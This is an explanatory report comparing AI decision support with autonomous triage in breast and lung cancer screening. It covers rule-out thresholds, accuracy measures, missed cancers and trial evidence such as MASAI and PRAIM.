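# Human oversight of AI in cancer screening: decision support and autonomous triage compared

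## How does cancer screening work, and what jobs can AI do in it?

Cancer screening means examining people who have no symptoms, to find tumours while they are easier to treat. Breast screening programmes offer women in a set age range a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two or three years. Lung programmes offer low-dose CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan of the chest, to people whose smoking history puts them at high risk. In both, radiologists (doctors trained to interpret medical images) search a very large number of scans, most of them normal, for a small number of cancers.

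Cancer screening programmes can use artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. In decision support, a human reader receives the AI's output but still examines the scan and makes the decision. In autonomous triage, also called rule-out, the AI scores the scans and reports those with low risk scores as normal, without a human reading them.

### A mammogram in a European programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme, which screens women aged 50 to 69 and takes four images of each woman, two per breast. Two radiologists read the images independently, a practice called double reading that is standard in most of Europe's organised programmes. If neither reader sees anything suspicious, the woman receives a normal result. If either does, both readers discuss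 the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. The programme recalls her for further tests, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, only if the suspicion remains after that discussion. If the results of those tests are also suspicious, a doctor takes a biopsy, a sample of tissue for the laboratory.

For most women, this sequence ends early. In the German study of about 462,000 women, some 118 of every 1,000 had their scans discussed at a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. At least one radiologist had AI support for a little over half of the women. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a similar pattern for BreastScreen Norway in 2024, with 72 per 1,000 at consensus, 32 recalls and 6 cancers.

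Programmes settle disagreements between readers in different ways. Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 or higher from either reader sends the case to a consensus meeting. Elsewhere a third reader, the arbiter, decides. Both procedures are forms of arbitration. The programme in Córdoba, Spain, has no arbitration and recalls a woman if either reader wants to, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram alone, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes. The number of readers matters for AI because a programme with two might use AI to replace one of them.

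The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimate that double reading finds about one more cancer per 1,000 women than single reading, detecting six of the seven cancers present rather than five. The three studies behind that estimate all used film mammography, which digital imaging has since largely replaced. The evidence on false alarms is less settled. The same three studies imply about 10 fewer per 1,000 women with double reading, while four cohort studies in the guidelines point to about 4 more.

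### A low-dose CT in a lung programme

England's lung screening programme invites people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked to a health check, and offers a scan to those whose calculated risk is high enough. Under NHS England's *Targeted screening for lung cancer with low radiation dose computed tomography* (2025), a radiologist then looks for nodules, small spots of denser tissue that are usually harmless. Software measures the volume of each solid nodule, and the radiologist checks by eye that the software has traced the nodule's edge correctly.

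After a first scan, the next step depends mainly on the size of any solid nodule. If the nodule is smaller than 80 cubic millimetres, or about 5 millimetres across, the participant returns for the next round two years later. If it is between 80 and 300 cubic millimetres, the programme scans again after three months and, if the nodule is stable, again nine months after that. For nodules of 300 cubic millimetres or more, the programme estimates the chance of cancer using the Brock model, a formula that combines facts about the person with features of the nodule. If the chance is 10% or more, the programme refers the participant to a lung cancer service.

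Volume is a better guide to a nodule's growth than width, because width changes little as a nodule grows. Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, note that a nodule that doubles in volume becomes only 26% wider, while two people measuring the same nodule by hand can differ by 1.7 millimetres. A 6-millimetre nodule could therefore double in volume and widen to only about 7.6 millimetres, a change small enough to be mistaken for measurement error.

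A lung scan thus has three possible results, while a mammogram usually has two. According to Snoeckx and colleagues, up to 80–85% of people screened get a negative result, and 10–20% get an indeterminate result and need an early repeat scan. People with a positive result go straight to further investigation. A person with lung nodules can still get a negative result if every nodule is below a size threshold. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging, for which Snoeckx and colleagues write, sets this threshold at 100 cubic millimetres, while England uses 80.

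### How programmes count hits and misses

One set of counts is enough to define the usual measures of accuracy. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives such a set for mammograms that radiologists at one American centre read without AI triage between 2006 and 2023.

| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
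|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 716 | 9,176 | 9,892 |
| Not recalled | 148 | 104,189 | 104,337 |
| Total | 864 | 113,365 | 114,229 |

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 83% (716 of 864). Specificity, the share of people without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 92% (104,189 of 113,365). The recall rate, the share of people screened who must come back for tests, was 8.7%, at least double the German and Norwegian figures. The cancer detection rate was 6.3 per 1,000 people screened.

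The 148 cancers in the second row are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Bernstein and colleagues followed each woman for 12 months. A programme that screens every two or three years leaves more time for interval cancers to appear, so its measured sensitivity will tend to be lower even if its readers are equally good. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. Even reviewers who know about the later cancer can see it on the earlier mammogram in only 20–25% of cases, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*.

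Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of scans called negative that are free of cancer. Here it was 104,189 of 104,337, or 99.86%. Because 99.24% of all the women had no cancer, a clinic that called every scan normal without looking would have had an NPV of 99.24%. The radiologists improved on that by 0.6 of a percentage point. Where cancer is this rare, an NPV above 99% does not by itself show that an AI system is good at detecting it.

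More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer because breast cancer is rare in any given year. The European Commission gives an annual incidence of 2.7 per 1,000 among women aged 50 to 69 in the European Union. Over two years, that comes to about 5 per 1,000, close to what a round of screening finds. A woman's first mammogram can also pick up tumours that have been growing unnoticed for longer. In the German study's group without AI, the modelled detection rate was 5.2 per 1,000 at later screens and 7.8 at first screens, still below 1%.

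Radiologists therefore spend nearly all their screening time on normal images. Autonomous triage is attractive mainly because it could reduce this work. Bernstein and colleagues argue that it suits rare diseases, since software can set aside many normal scans while missing few cancers. The number missed depends on the rule-out threshold, the score below which no one reads the scan.

### Five jobs for AI

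*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Most of the studies were simulations on past scans, and AI's role differed considerably among them. The table lists the main roles, from least to most autonomous.

| The AI's job | Who reads the scan | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Marking findings for a reader | All the usual readers, with the AI's marks on view | The reader can ignore any mark; the AI has no vote |
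| Warning after a human has called a scan normal | All the usual readers, before any warning appears | The AI can ask for a second look; a human accepts or rejects the warning |
| Replacing the second reader | One human, plus an arbiter if the human and the AI disagree | The arbiter can overrule both |
| Deciding between one and two readers | One human for lower scores, two for the highest | A human can recall any woman, whatever the score; on lower scores no second reader checks the first |
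| Reporting a scan as normal unread | Nobody, if the score is below the threshold; one or two humans otherwise | Nobody can overrule the normal result before it goes out |

Marking is the oldest of the five ideas and the least disruptive. Sossavi and colleagues found two studies of it, in which radiologists could call up coloured maps and scores during an ordinary reading but did not have to act on any score. England's lung protocol allows computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots, only in this kind of role. CAD may run alongside the radiologist or as a second reader, and the radiologist decides what to do about each nodule.

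The warning comes later. In the German study, the radiologist first read the mammogram unaided. If she called it normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert outlined the suspect area, and she had to confirm or change her decision. In GEMINI, a Scottish evaluation, the alert came later still, after two readers had passed the scan. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the software flagged 1,345 such scans among 10,889 women. Human reviewers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. The reviewers turned down about 96% of the warnings, which suggests that a programme relies heavily on human judgement even when the AI helps to find cancers.

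When AI replaces the second reader, its decision counts alongside the remaining radiologist's. In the most common design, another human settles any disagreement between them. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this on the past mammograms of 50,000 women from two English centres, with 22 readers arbitrating 8,732 cases. The combination was noninferior to two human readers on sensitivity and specificity, meaning it was not worse by more than a set margin, here 5%. The arbiters rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also rejected some recalls of women whose cancers were found later, between screens or at the next round, and so missed some chances for earlier diagnosis.

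Some designs have no arbiter. Under an either-positive rule, the AI alone can recall a woman for tests, and no human can stop the recall before she returns. GEMINI simulated a more cautious version, in which the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that the scan was normal. If they disagreed, a second human read the scan. Any of these designs would save a modest amount of staff time. In Norway, where a typical reading takes 25 seconds, Hovda and colleagues estimate that replacing one of the two readers on every scan would free about 3.2 full-time years of work nationally, or 4.5% of the workload of radiologists at the country's breast centres.

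Software that sets how many people read a scan, sometimes none, also determines how closely the programme checks each woman. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, AI could clear between 20% and 70% of scans unread. Several designs also let the AI recall the highest-scoring women without a reader. Automatic clearance is riskier than automatic recall, because a mistaken recall comes to light when a doctor examines the woman at her next appointment, whereas a mistaken all-clear sends her home without that examination.

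The July 2026 printing of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests adding AI support to double reading, but suggests against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guideline group rates the certainty of the evidence for them as very low.

### Three meanings of "triage"

In US medical device regulation, triage means changing the order in which radiologists read scans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a class for such software in 2018 and later wrote it into the federal rules (FDA, 2020). FDA's *Product Classification* describes a product that identifies or prioritises urgent images for review. Under the rule, which the software firm Innolitics reproduces, the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Prioritisation is a clearer name for this,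 since a human still reads every scan.

In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, triage determined the number of readers, with one radiologist reading each low-risk mammogram and two reading each high-risk one (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). In AITIC, a Spanish study, no radiologist read the low-risk scans (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). Only the use in AITIC is autonomous triage. Product names don't distinguish these uses. The German software's "normal triaging" feature tags scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist, but radiologists still read every tagged scan.

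### Case-level and system-level oversight

Those tagged scans help show what a human reader adds. Among women whose radiologists used the AI, the software tagged about 155,000 examinations as normal. The radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to consensus and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. If the tag had been final, those 20 women, about one in every 7,700 tagged, would have received a normal result, and nearly 1,900 others would have been spared a recall.

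The radiologists were exercising case-level oversight, in which a human checks each scan before the result goes out. The alternative is system-level oversight, in which humans check the AI's performance across many scans. They validate it before use, then audit and monitor it, and can restrict or stop it. System-level oversight could reveal that an AI system was missing more cancers than it should, but it could not have identified those 20 women in time.

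Screening programmes already oversee their human readers through system-wide checks. NHS England requires each lung screening site to name a radiologist who monitors reporting performance and to submit data to a national audit. It also asks sites to log each update of the software that measures nodules. Such checks supplement a human reading when AI is used for decision support, but they are the only safeguard for scans that autonomous triage leaves unread. The comparison between the two arrangements therefore depends largely on whether these checks are sufficient on their own.

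Hovda and colleagues interpret the European Union's AI Act as requiring humans to oversee decisions AI makes in health care, so they consider replacing one of two radiologists the furthest a screening programme can go for now. They add that "overseen" still needs a definition, which might allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. Autonomous triage is ruled out if oversight means that someone must look at each scan, but if monitoring the error rate is enough, a programme could comply without a radiologist ever opening the image.

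## How is a scan judged safe to leave unread?

In autonomous triage, a programme sets a rule-out threshold in advance and leaves unread any mammogram whose AI score falls below it. In lung screening, nodule volume can be used instead of an AI score. The safety of leaving scans unread depends on what the score measures and how the programme chose the threshold.

### From image to score

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, describe each step of a system they built to clear mammograms. The software crops each image to the breast, blacks out the background and resizes the image. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, converts the image into numbers that describe its features. A final layer combines those numbers into one score between 0 and 1. The software uses the highest score among a woman's images for the whole examination, so one suspicious image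 is enough to send the case to a radiologist.

Transpara, a commercial product, works similarly. It scores four regions of a mammogram and reports the highest score, according to *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

A score of 0.05 does not necessarily mean a 5% chance of cancer. Shafie and colleagues trained their network on batches in which one image in four showed a breast with cancer, because the batches would otherwise have contained too few cancers for it to learn from. Cancer is far rarer among women who come for screening, so the scores are not true probabilities. This matters less for rule-out, because the software only has to rank cancers above normal scans. But a threshold suited to one product is meaningless for another, and some products do not use a scale from 0 to 1.

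### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, researchers run the software on past scans with known outcomes. Shafie and colleagues used one-fifth of their cases for this and kept the rest for testing. They chose the highest threshold that left at least 98% of the cancers in the first group above it, then applied it unchanged to the test cases.

In their data from the screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, the first group contained only 30 cancers. Missing even one would have cut sensitivity to 97%, so the researchers had to set the threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer. When they trained the network in the standard way, the threshold failed the test because it missed more than 2% of the cancers in the second group. A modified version of the network passed and cleared 19.7% of cases to be left unread. In each round of its training, the researchers recalculated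 a provisional threshold and penalised the network for any cancer image that scored below it or only just above.

*A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) shows why the second group is necessary. That study also set its threshold at the lowest score of any known cancer, but counted misses in the same scans. The threshold would have left 43.8% of examinations unread and prevented 31.7% of unnecessary recalls without missing a cancer. However, a threshold set this way cannot miss a known cancer in the scans used to set it, and another group of women could easily include a cancer with a lower score.

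Even a proper test can come out well by luck, so Shafie and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the cancer rate among the cleared cases. For the Canadian data the limit was 0.70%, with 99% confidence. This corresponds to a single cancer among the roughly 950 cases the software cleared, a rate of about 0.1%. The limit is much higher than that rate because the sample is small. The Canadian data contained an unusually high share of cancers, about 2.5%. In an ordinary programme only about 0.6% of women screened have cancer, so a limit of 0.70% would offer little reassurance. A programme would need tens of thousands of cleared scans to show that their cancer rate is low.

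The programme would also need local scans to set the threshold. When Shafie and colleagues trained the system on American and Australian mammograms and applied it to the Canadian ones, they reset the threshold on a sample of the Canadian data, because the same software can produce a different spread of scores at a different site. With the reset threshold, the system cleared 13% of cases and met the 98% target. A threshold that suits the local population at first may not always suit it, so the programme also needs a way to detect any later rise in misses.

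### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold saves more reading and prevents more false alarms, but leaves more scans with cancer unread. Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of whom worked at the FDA, examined this trade-off in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023). They used an earlier American study that had simulated rule-out on 26,540 mammograms radiologists had already read.

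| Scans ruled out | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 96.0% |
| 70% | 75.9% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 53.9% | 98.8% |

Leaving the first 10% of scans unread lowered sensitivity by half a percentage point, while going from 70% to 90% lowered it by 22 points. Fan and colleagues explain that in a simulation like this, sensitivity can only fall and specificity can only rise. The simulation keeps every decision the radiologists made on the remaining scans, so if the software removes a scan on which a radiologist had found cancer, no new detection can offset the loss.

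Detection fell more gradually in Norwegian data on 122,969 examinations. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Leaving scores 1 to 5 unread would have halved the reading workload, lowered the cancer detection rate from 6.1 to 6.0 per 1,000, and lowered the recall rate from 3.2% to 2.6%. Leaving everything below 10 unread would have lowered detection to 5.3 per 1,000 and recalls to 1.2%.

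Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable to find one more cancer. Fan and colleagues infer this number from radiologists' behaviour. A radiologist who recalls more women finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy women, and the point at which she stops suggests how many false alarms she would accept. An earlier study put the figure at 162 for American radiologists, and Fan and colleagues estimate 111 for European double reading.

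In the American simulation, about 7 women in 1,000 had cancer. Ruling out 30% of scans would therefore miss about 18 more cancers per 100,000 women and prevent about 1,300 false alarms, or roughly 70 for each additional cancer missed. If finding one cancer is worth 162 false alarms, this does more harm than good. Fan and colleagues found no threshold in either the American or the Norwegian data that significantly improved on ordinary reading. However, their measure does not count radiologists' time, and they suggest that the time saved might justify the small loss when the software rules out only a modest share of scans. Bernstein and colleagues object to the ratio itself, which they consider difficult to define and to defend on economic or ethical grounds.

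### Why a high NPV proves little

An NPV above 99% is easy to reach when cancer is rare, as the American screening figures showed, so software can reach it and still miss many cancers. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer, and the software rules out 60% of the scans. If 3% of the cancers score below the threshold, 18 of the 60,000 women whose scans no one reads have cancer, and the NPV is 99.97%.

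If the programme had instead picked the 60,000 scans at random, they would contain 360 cancers, 20 times as many, and the NPV would still be 99.4%. The table adds two scenarios between these.

| Cancers below the threshold | Cancers in 60,000 unread scans | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 | 99.97% |
| 10% | 60 | 99.90% |
| 25% | 150 | 99.75% |
| 60% (scans picked at random) | 360 | 99.40% |

Software that sent home a quarter of all women with cancer without anyone reading their scans would have a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.75%. The share or number of cancers below the threshold is much more informative. An upper limit on that number helps allow for small samples. If a programme had observed 18 cancers among 60,000 cleared scans, the method that Shafie and colleagues use would put the upper limit at about 31 cancers, or 0.05% of cleared scans.

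### Gross and net misses

A radiologist would not have found the cancer in all 18 women in the example, because radiologists miss cancers too. Bernstein and colleagues therefore distinguish gross misses, which are all the cancers among the unread scans, from net misses, which are only those a radiologist would have found.

To count both, they took the 114,229 American mammograms described earlier, for which they knew each radiologist's original decision. They scored the scans with Mirai, a freely available model that estimates a woman's risk of cancer within a year. At a threshold of 0.05, the unread scans contained 49 cancers. Radiologists had found 30 of these and missed 19, so there were 49 gross misses and 30 net misses. Radiologists had caught 61% of these low-scoring cancers, compared with 83% of all cancers. If the same share applied to the invented example, the 18 gross misses would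 include about 11 net misses.

Net misses are fewer when the AI and the radiologist tend to overlook the same cancers. Mastrianni and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given accuracy of each, rule-out works better the more closely the AI's and the radiologist's scores agree on cancers and the less closely they agree on healthy scans. When they agree on cancers, the cancers in the scans the AI removes are mostly ones the radiologist would have missed anyway. But if they also agree on healthy scans, the AI removes scans the radiologist would have cleared and leaves the false alarms in place.

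They checked the theory against real mammograms. In data from Stockholm, the correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologists' decisions on cancers was 0.67. A threshold that cleared half of the healthy scans lowered the radiologists' sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four breast-density groups. In a small test set from Emory University in Atlanta, the correlation was 0.40, and a threshold that cleared half of the healthy images lowered sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7%.

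Agreement can explain only part of that difference, because the software in Stockholm was also more accurate. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.91, compared with 0.79 at Emory. AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen scan with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy scan.

In theory, the opposite is true when the AI can recall women by itself. It then adds most if it finds the cancers that the radiologist overlooks. Software that works well as a second reader may therefore be a poor choice for rule-out, so a programme can't assume that evidence for one use applies to the other.

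### Cancers gained among the scans still read

Rule-out might also help radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed. In the invented example, the 40,000 scans left to read contain 582 cancers, so the share with cancer rises from 0.6% to about 1.5%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists may do better when they have fewer scans to read, cancer is more common among those scans, and they know the software did not clear them. For the same reasons, radiologists may also recall more healthy women. In AITIC, the Spanish study in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate each rose by about 15%, according to Allegretto.

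The framework that Bernstein and colleagues propose subtracts the extra cancers found from the net misses. It has four main quantities:

- the caseload reduction rate, which is the share of all scans that no one reads
- the gross false omission rate, which is gross misses divided by unread scans
- the net false omission rate, which is net misses divided by unread scans
- the adjusted net false omission rate, which subtracts the extra cancers found from the net misses before dividing by unread scans

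The third quantity can be calculated from past data, but the fourth depends on an assumption. Bernstein and colleagues assumed that, in the scans they still read, radiologists would find 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the cancers they had previously missed. The table gives the results for two thresholds as numbers of cancers.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
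| Gross misses | 49 | 223 |
| Net misses | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed among the scans still read | 129 | 66 |
| Balance if they now find 10% of those | 17 more missed | 134 more missed |
| Balance if they now find 30% | 9 fewer missed | 121 more missed |
| Balance if they now find 70% | 60 fewer missed | 95 more missed |

Youden's J, a standard statistical rule, would select the higher threshold. It picks the point where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is largest, so it gives a percentage point of each equal weight. That is a strange weighting for screening, because specificity concerns healthy women and sensitivity concerns women with cancer. At this threshold, even if the radiologists found all 66 cancers they had missed, the programme would still miss 75 more than before.

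At the lower threshold, the radiologists would need to find about 23% of the cancers they had missed to break even. Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% for illustration, but the true share is unknown. They propose measuring it in a study where radiologists read the same scans with and without rule-out, at several thresholds. A regulator could then set the threshold where the adjusted net rate reaches zero. If radiologists found 70% of the cancers they had missed, about 53% of scans could go unread at that threshold.

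Some women would be worse off even if the number of diagnoses lost equalled the number gained. With the 0.05 threshold and the 30% assumption, 30 women lose a diagnosis that a radiologist would have made, while about 39 different women gain one, a net gain of about nine diagnoses for the programme.

The same data can be compared with the exchange rate that Fan and colleagues use, which is 162 false alarms prevented for each missed cancer. Ruling out scans that score below 0.05 would have prevented 2,444 false alarms, or about 81 for each net miss. With a threshold of 0.20, the figure is 41. Both are well short of 162, unless the extra cancers are real. The exchange looks favourable only with a threshold of 0.02, which would have left about 10% of scans unread, prevented 593 false alarms and missed two cancers.

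These figures come from one centre and one model, and Mirai is not designed to detect visible tumours. It also read only the two-dimensional images, although radiologists had three-dimensional ones for some of the women. Cancers that appeared after the 12-month follow-up do not count as misses for either the software or the radiologists. The method should transfer to other products and programmes better than the figures.

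### Leaving uncertain scans to radiologists

A single threshold treats all scans below it alike, including those on which the software is unreliable. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes an alternative tested by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Their software gives each examination a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, the result is normal if the probability of cancer is low, and the programme recalls the woman if it is high. Two radiologists read all other examinations.

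Verboom and colleagues tried this on 41,469 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme, using half of the women to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The software was uncertain in 61.9% of examinations, so radiologists would have read those and left the other 38% to the AI. The rates of cancer detection and recall were almost the same as with ordinary double reading (6.6 and 6.7 per 1,000 for detection, 23.6 and 23.9 per 1,000 for recall).

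The software was more accurate when it was confident (AUC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers measured uncertainty. They used entropy, which is highest when a prediction falls midway between cancer and no cancer, so the confident group excludes the borderline cases that are hardest to classify. In practice the method may work much like a pair of thresholds, with radiologists reading the scans that score between them.

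Two invasive cancers had scores of 40 and 44, low enough for the AI to have called them normal, but their uncertainty was high, at 0.86 and 0.98, so both would have gone to radiologists. The strategy would have missed one cancer that double reading had found, an early, non-invasive tumour in a 52-year-old woman. It had a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as confident. The first radiologist had also called that breast normal, and the woman was recalled only after the second disagreed and the case went to arbitration.

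Cancer was slightly more common among the examinations the AI was confident about than among the uncertain ones (9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000), because the confident group included obvious cancers as well as obvious normals. Confidence alone therefore doesn't show that a scan is low risk. The AI would also have made nearly a fifth of all recall decisions alone, so the results do not describe a system that only rules out cancer. The researchers, quoted in the health care publication AJMC, suggest a narrower version in which the AI would act alone only on low-scoring examinations where it was confident, and radiologists would read all the rest. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so under either version a radiologist would read their scans more often than other women's.

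A few years earlier, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar division of work, in which the AI defers uncertain cases to radiologists. They added a second step, in which the AI looks for cancers that the radiologist has missed.

### Putting a price on errors

In 2025, Mehmet Eren Ahsen and colleagues published a model in *Nature Communications* that compares the costs of three screening strategies. A news release from Ahsen's university, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, describes them. In the first, radiologists read every mammogram. In the second, full automation, the AI reads them all. In the third, delegation, the AI clears low-risk scans and passes the rest to radiologists. The model adds up the costs of the AI, radiologists' time, follow-up tests and lawsuits over missed cancers.

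Delegation was usually cheapest, saving up to 30.1% compared with radiologists alone. It worked best where cancer was uncommon or moderately common, because the AI could clear many scans at little risk. Where cancer is more common, missed cases cost more in total, which strengthens the case for human reading. Using radiologists alone is cheapest if they are very accurate and lawsuits are expensive, particularly if courts hold AI to a stricter standard than doctors. Full automation is cheapest only if the AI is extremely accurate, although Ahsen suggests that relying heavily on AI could also make sense in countries with few radiologists.

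The model's results depend on how it values a missed cancer, which it counts mainly as the cost of a possible lawsuit. That is the provider's loss, and it could be much smaller than the woman's. The accuracy data come from an international contest in 2016–17, so the finding that radiologists outperform AI on difficult scans may no longer hold. If current software is much better than the contest entries, the same model would favour leaving more scans to AI.

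## What happens when AI assists but a radiologist still reads every mammogram?

Decision support is easier to test on current patients than rule-out, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram. The evidence for it is therefore stronger, and includes a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Most studies of rule-out use past scans, because few programmes have been willing to leave a current patient's mammogram unread (AITIC is an exception).

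### MASAI, a randomised trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned women attending screening in Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how radiologists read it. Sossavi and colleagues list the rules:

- for scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the scan without seeing any AI marks
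- for scores of 8 and 9, one radiologist read it with the AI's marks on view
- for a score of 10, two radiologists read it with the marks on view

The programme also recalled women in the top 1% of scores unless the radiologist judged the finding an obvious false alarm.

Because MASAI's triage only ever removed the second reader, the trial can't show what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring scans.

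Each score on the scale covers about a tenth of scans, so of every 100 women, roughly 90 need one reading and 10 need two. That makes 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The trial's interim analysis of about 80,000 women found a 44% reduction, with no increase in arbitration.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for 105,915 women.

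| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of types other than luminal A, usually the slowest-growing | 43 | 59 |

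The equal specificity means the AI did not cause more false alarms. In each group, the programme recalled about 1.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

### What noninferiority on interval cancers means

The researchers chose interval cancers as the main outcome because a count of cancers found at screening doesn't show how many were missed. They decided in advance to call AI-supported reading noninferior if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The observed rate was 12% lower than the control group's (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for noninferiority.

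The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish a decrease, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range compatible with the data as 28 more to 70 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

The margin also reflects a judgement about how much harm would be acceptable. It allows a rate up to 20 per cent above the control group's, or about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The AI-supported group met this margin narrowly. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and by a standard approximation, two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper confidence limit past 1.20.

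### Where did the extra cancers come from?

Based on the rates in the table, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 29% more with AI. At the interim analysis, it had found 244 in the AI group and 203 in the control group, or 20% more.

The AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers, but it should have had about 76 fewer if every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have become an interval cancer. That leaves about 65 more known cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have put similar numbers of tumours in each group. Chance may explain some of them. Others were probably growing slowly enough that the control group's radiologists would find them at the next screening or later, in which case the AI brought the diagnosis forward. The rest may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused symptoms, so women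 are treated for them without benefit.

About two years of follow-up is too short to tell which of these explanations is right. Comparing the number of cancers found at the next screening round would help, because earlier diagnosis should leave fewer to find in the AI group, while overdiagnosis would not.

Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no woman avoids an interval cancer. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the extra detections, and the drop in interval cancers contributes less than a third.

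Some of the evidence suggests a real benefit. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and carry a greater risk of overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer large or more aggressive interval cancers. However, the researchers present those counts as descriptive, and differences of 10 or 16 cancers are too small to support firm conclusions.

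The MASAI trial changed both the number of readers and the AI marks they saw, so its results can't be used to estimate the effect of the marks alone. It also compared this combination with double reading, so the effect could differ in a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM, the German study described earlier, tested AI in routine practice. Its software tagged scans that looked normal and warned radiologists when they had dismissed a suspicious one.

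Vara (2026), the software's maker, describes an earlier simulation of this combination of normal tags and warnings on 24,501 stored mammograms. The researchers set the normal tag so that 98% of the cancers found at screening would not receive it, and the warning so that 99% of healthy scans would not trigger it. About half of the scans were tagged normal. The simulated programme's sensitivity rose by 3.9 percentage points from 59.7%. That starting figure was low partly because the sample included more interval cancers than cancers found at screening.

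Sossavi and colleagues report that in PRAIM, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, while the recall rate did not change. Median reading time fell from 67 seconds to 39.

However, PRAIM did not assign women to AI at random. Radiologists chose whether to use it, and a woman counted as screened with AI if at least one of her two radiologists did. The groups could therefore have differed for reasons unrelated to the AI's effect. Suppose radiologists screen 100,000 women and find 600 cancers. They use AI for half of the women, but it makes no difference to how many cancers they find. If they tend to use it for scans that look difficult, the AI half might contain 324 of the cancers and the other half 276, instead of 300 each. The detection rate would then appear 17% higher with AI, which is almost the whole difference in PRAIM.

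The bias could also make the software look less helpful than it was. The normal tags appeared in the worklist and could influence a radiologist's choice of whether to use the AI. If radiologists preferred to use it for tagged scans, the AI group would contain fewer cancers. This preference would also make reading with the AI look faster, because tagged scans are easier to read.

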